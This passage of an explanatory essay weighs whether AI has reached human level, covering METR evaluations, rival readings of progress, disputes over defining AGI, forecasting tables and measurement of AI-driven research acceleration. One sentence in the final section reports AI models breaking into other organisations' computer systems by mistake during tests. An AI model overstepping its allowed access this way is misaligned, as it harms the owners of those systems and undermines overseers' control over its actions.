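### Are the gains confined to tasks with a test?

Better models have appeared since that study, but the results in METR's November update are consistent with it. In one task, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

Gains have been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as Demski and Benson-Tilsen both expected, but other work has improved too. The agents in the Kirgis study proposed hypotheses that experts found reasonable, which GPT-3 could hardly have done. Those agents also wrote better papers when they reasoned for longer, so some of what helps with checkable work also helps with work a computer can't check. But nobody has measured progress on judgement often enough, or for long enough, to draw a trend. Today's figures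 would look the same whether the models' judgement is improving slowly or improving quickly from a low level.

### Two readings of the record

An optimist can say that AI is approaching human level. The length of task a model can finish has grown from seconds to days in six years. Researchers have removed many of the weaknesses that critics named, without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The latest weakness critics have named is judgement, and the optimist sees no reason why researchers can't remove that too.

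*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, gives the other reading. People can't see the full size of some problems until they have solved part of them. Engineers had to teach a car to stay in its lane before they could learn how it would cope with fire hoses, or with pranksters who put traffic cones on its bonnet. One driverless car stopped in wet concrete. Doctors likewise learned from early cancer drugs that cancer was many diseases. On this view, AI is mastering a growing set of well-specified tasks, but each success shows that the task needed less general intelligence than people had thought, so human-level AI still looks about as far away as before.

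The scores can't show how close AI is to human level, because they leave out requirements nobody has discovered yet. Suppose human-level AI has a fixed number of requirements, and researchers have discovered 100 of them and met 90. They then discover another 100 and meet 90 of those. Their score is still 90%, and the number of known failures has doubled from 10 to 20, even though they have met twice as many requirements. The 180 they have met are 72% of the total if there are 250 requirements, but less than 2% if there are 10,000.

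The essay's examples suggest that the number needn't be enormous. When the essay appeared, driverless cars were years late and their makers were still meeting surprises. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its engineers needed cars that could usually do something safe when something strange happened on the road, even if nobody had thought of it in advance.

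The list of weaknesses has also changed less than the second reading implies. According to the essay, the tasks models could do then took a few minutes and required no backtracking. Three years later, the agents in the Kirgis study went back and redid individual experiments, but didn't abandon a failing project. This looks like the same weakness on a larger scale. We would expect this if researchers were gradually overcoming the difficulty, but concluding that the rest will follow in the same way would be committing the first-step fallacy.

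On balance, the record since 2023 fits the first reading better than the essay's author would probably have predicted, but it doesn't show how much work remains before AI reaches human level. The week-long tasks are longer versions of a kind of work models could already do, and most human work also involves deciding what to do.

### Has it already arrived?

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models were already AGI. Earlier systems had each done one thing, while the new ones could discuss almost any subject, in many languages, and attempt tasks that nobody had trained them for. The two compared these models with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and awkward to program, and later computers were faster and more convenient but no more general.

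Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a similar case in Nature in 2026, arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They thought we would already call some machines generally intelligent if we judged them by the standards we apply to one another. Turing's test is one such standard. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like a particular kind of human, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Turing had hoped only that judges would be wrong 30% of the time.

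Brockman's claim about Astra was more tentative than some headlines suggested. Live Science quotes him as expecting that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Scientific American, Sam Altman had already said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment, and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

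ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Others reject the concept of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that it doesn't exist in machines or people, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

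These people disagree about much less than it seems. Chen could accept that no model has designed an evaluation METR would use, and Gopnik could accept that a model can finish a week of programming. Under Google DeepMind's levels, ChatGPT counted as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, when it was about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks. Someone who sets the standard at an unskilled person can say AGI arrived years ago, while someone who sets it at a good research scientist can say it hasn't arrived, even if both accept the same test results. They do have a factual disagreement about whether good results come from a general ability or from preparation for the test.

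OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to settle whether AGI had arrived. Their early agreement limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it and Microsoft had an incentive to object. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. They revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI now shares revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and regardless of its technical progress, so declaring AGI no longer ends the payments. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032.

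### Dates depend on definitions

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecast, 2026 | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-only Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a model car, and does very well on exams and programming problems | October 2032 |
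| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and about 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of the two questions by July. Many of the same people probably answered both, so most of the four-year difference likely comes from the definitions. Part of the wait may also have little to do with AI, since the questions require someone to run the specified tests on a single system and announce the results.

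The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its definition excludes physical work, which ought to make it easier to meet than one that requires assembling a model car. But it also requires AI to beat a very good professional in every occupation it covers, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2047, close to the experts'.

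The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a conditional median of 2050 means roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional median would be later. The 2050 and 2032 dates aren't directly comparable as estimates of when AGI will arrive, because they come from different forecasters, refer to different events and are different kinds of number. We can't tell from the figures how much of the 18-year gap comes from each difference.

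### Would it matter if nobody noticed?

People might reasonably care more about what a machine does than about whether it is human-level. A machine that takes over most office work will put people out of their jobs whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Live Science mentions that AI models have already broken into other organisations' computer systems by mistake during tests, and the owners of those systems did not need a definition of AGI to know that something had happened. The recent warnings in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) are also mostly about events. Paul Christiano, for example, thinks there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, a view the magazine describes as an outlier.

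Some companies therefore watch for AI's effects instead. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has said it will have taken specific precautions by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. This threshold is exact and doesn't require a definition of intelligence. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

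METR then spent 11 weeks at the company to check. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. But the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and METR measured it on well-specified tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR thought extra computing power didn't explain the increase, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it.

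Anthropic had a definition in this case, but people inside and outside the company still can't say with confidence whether it has been met. Judging AI by its effects avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but someone then has to measure those effects and work out what caused them, and large effects can arrive before anyone has finished.

Failing to recognise human-level AI would matter most where a decision depends on its arrival. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, so a law using the term without defining it might never take effect, or take effect at a time nobody intended. A research field with no stopping rule could also continue past the point where its members would have wanted to stop.

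Announcing human-level AI too early would cause different problems. A company that believed its model was human-level might put it in charge of a research programme because it could do a week's programming. If the model behaved like the agents in the Kirgis study, it would run the experiments competently, but it would drop the best ideas on the first day and then defend the remaining ones with more than half of its budget unspent.
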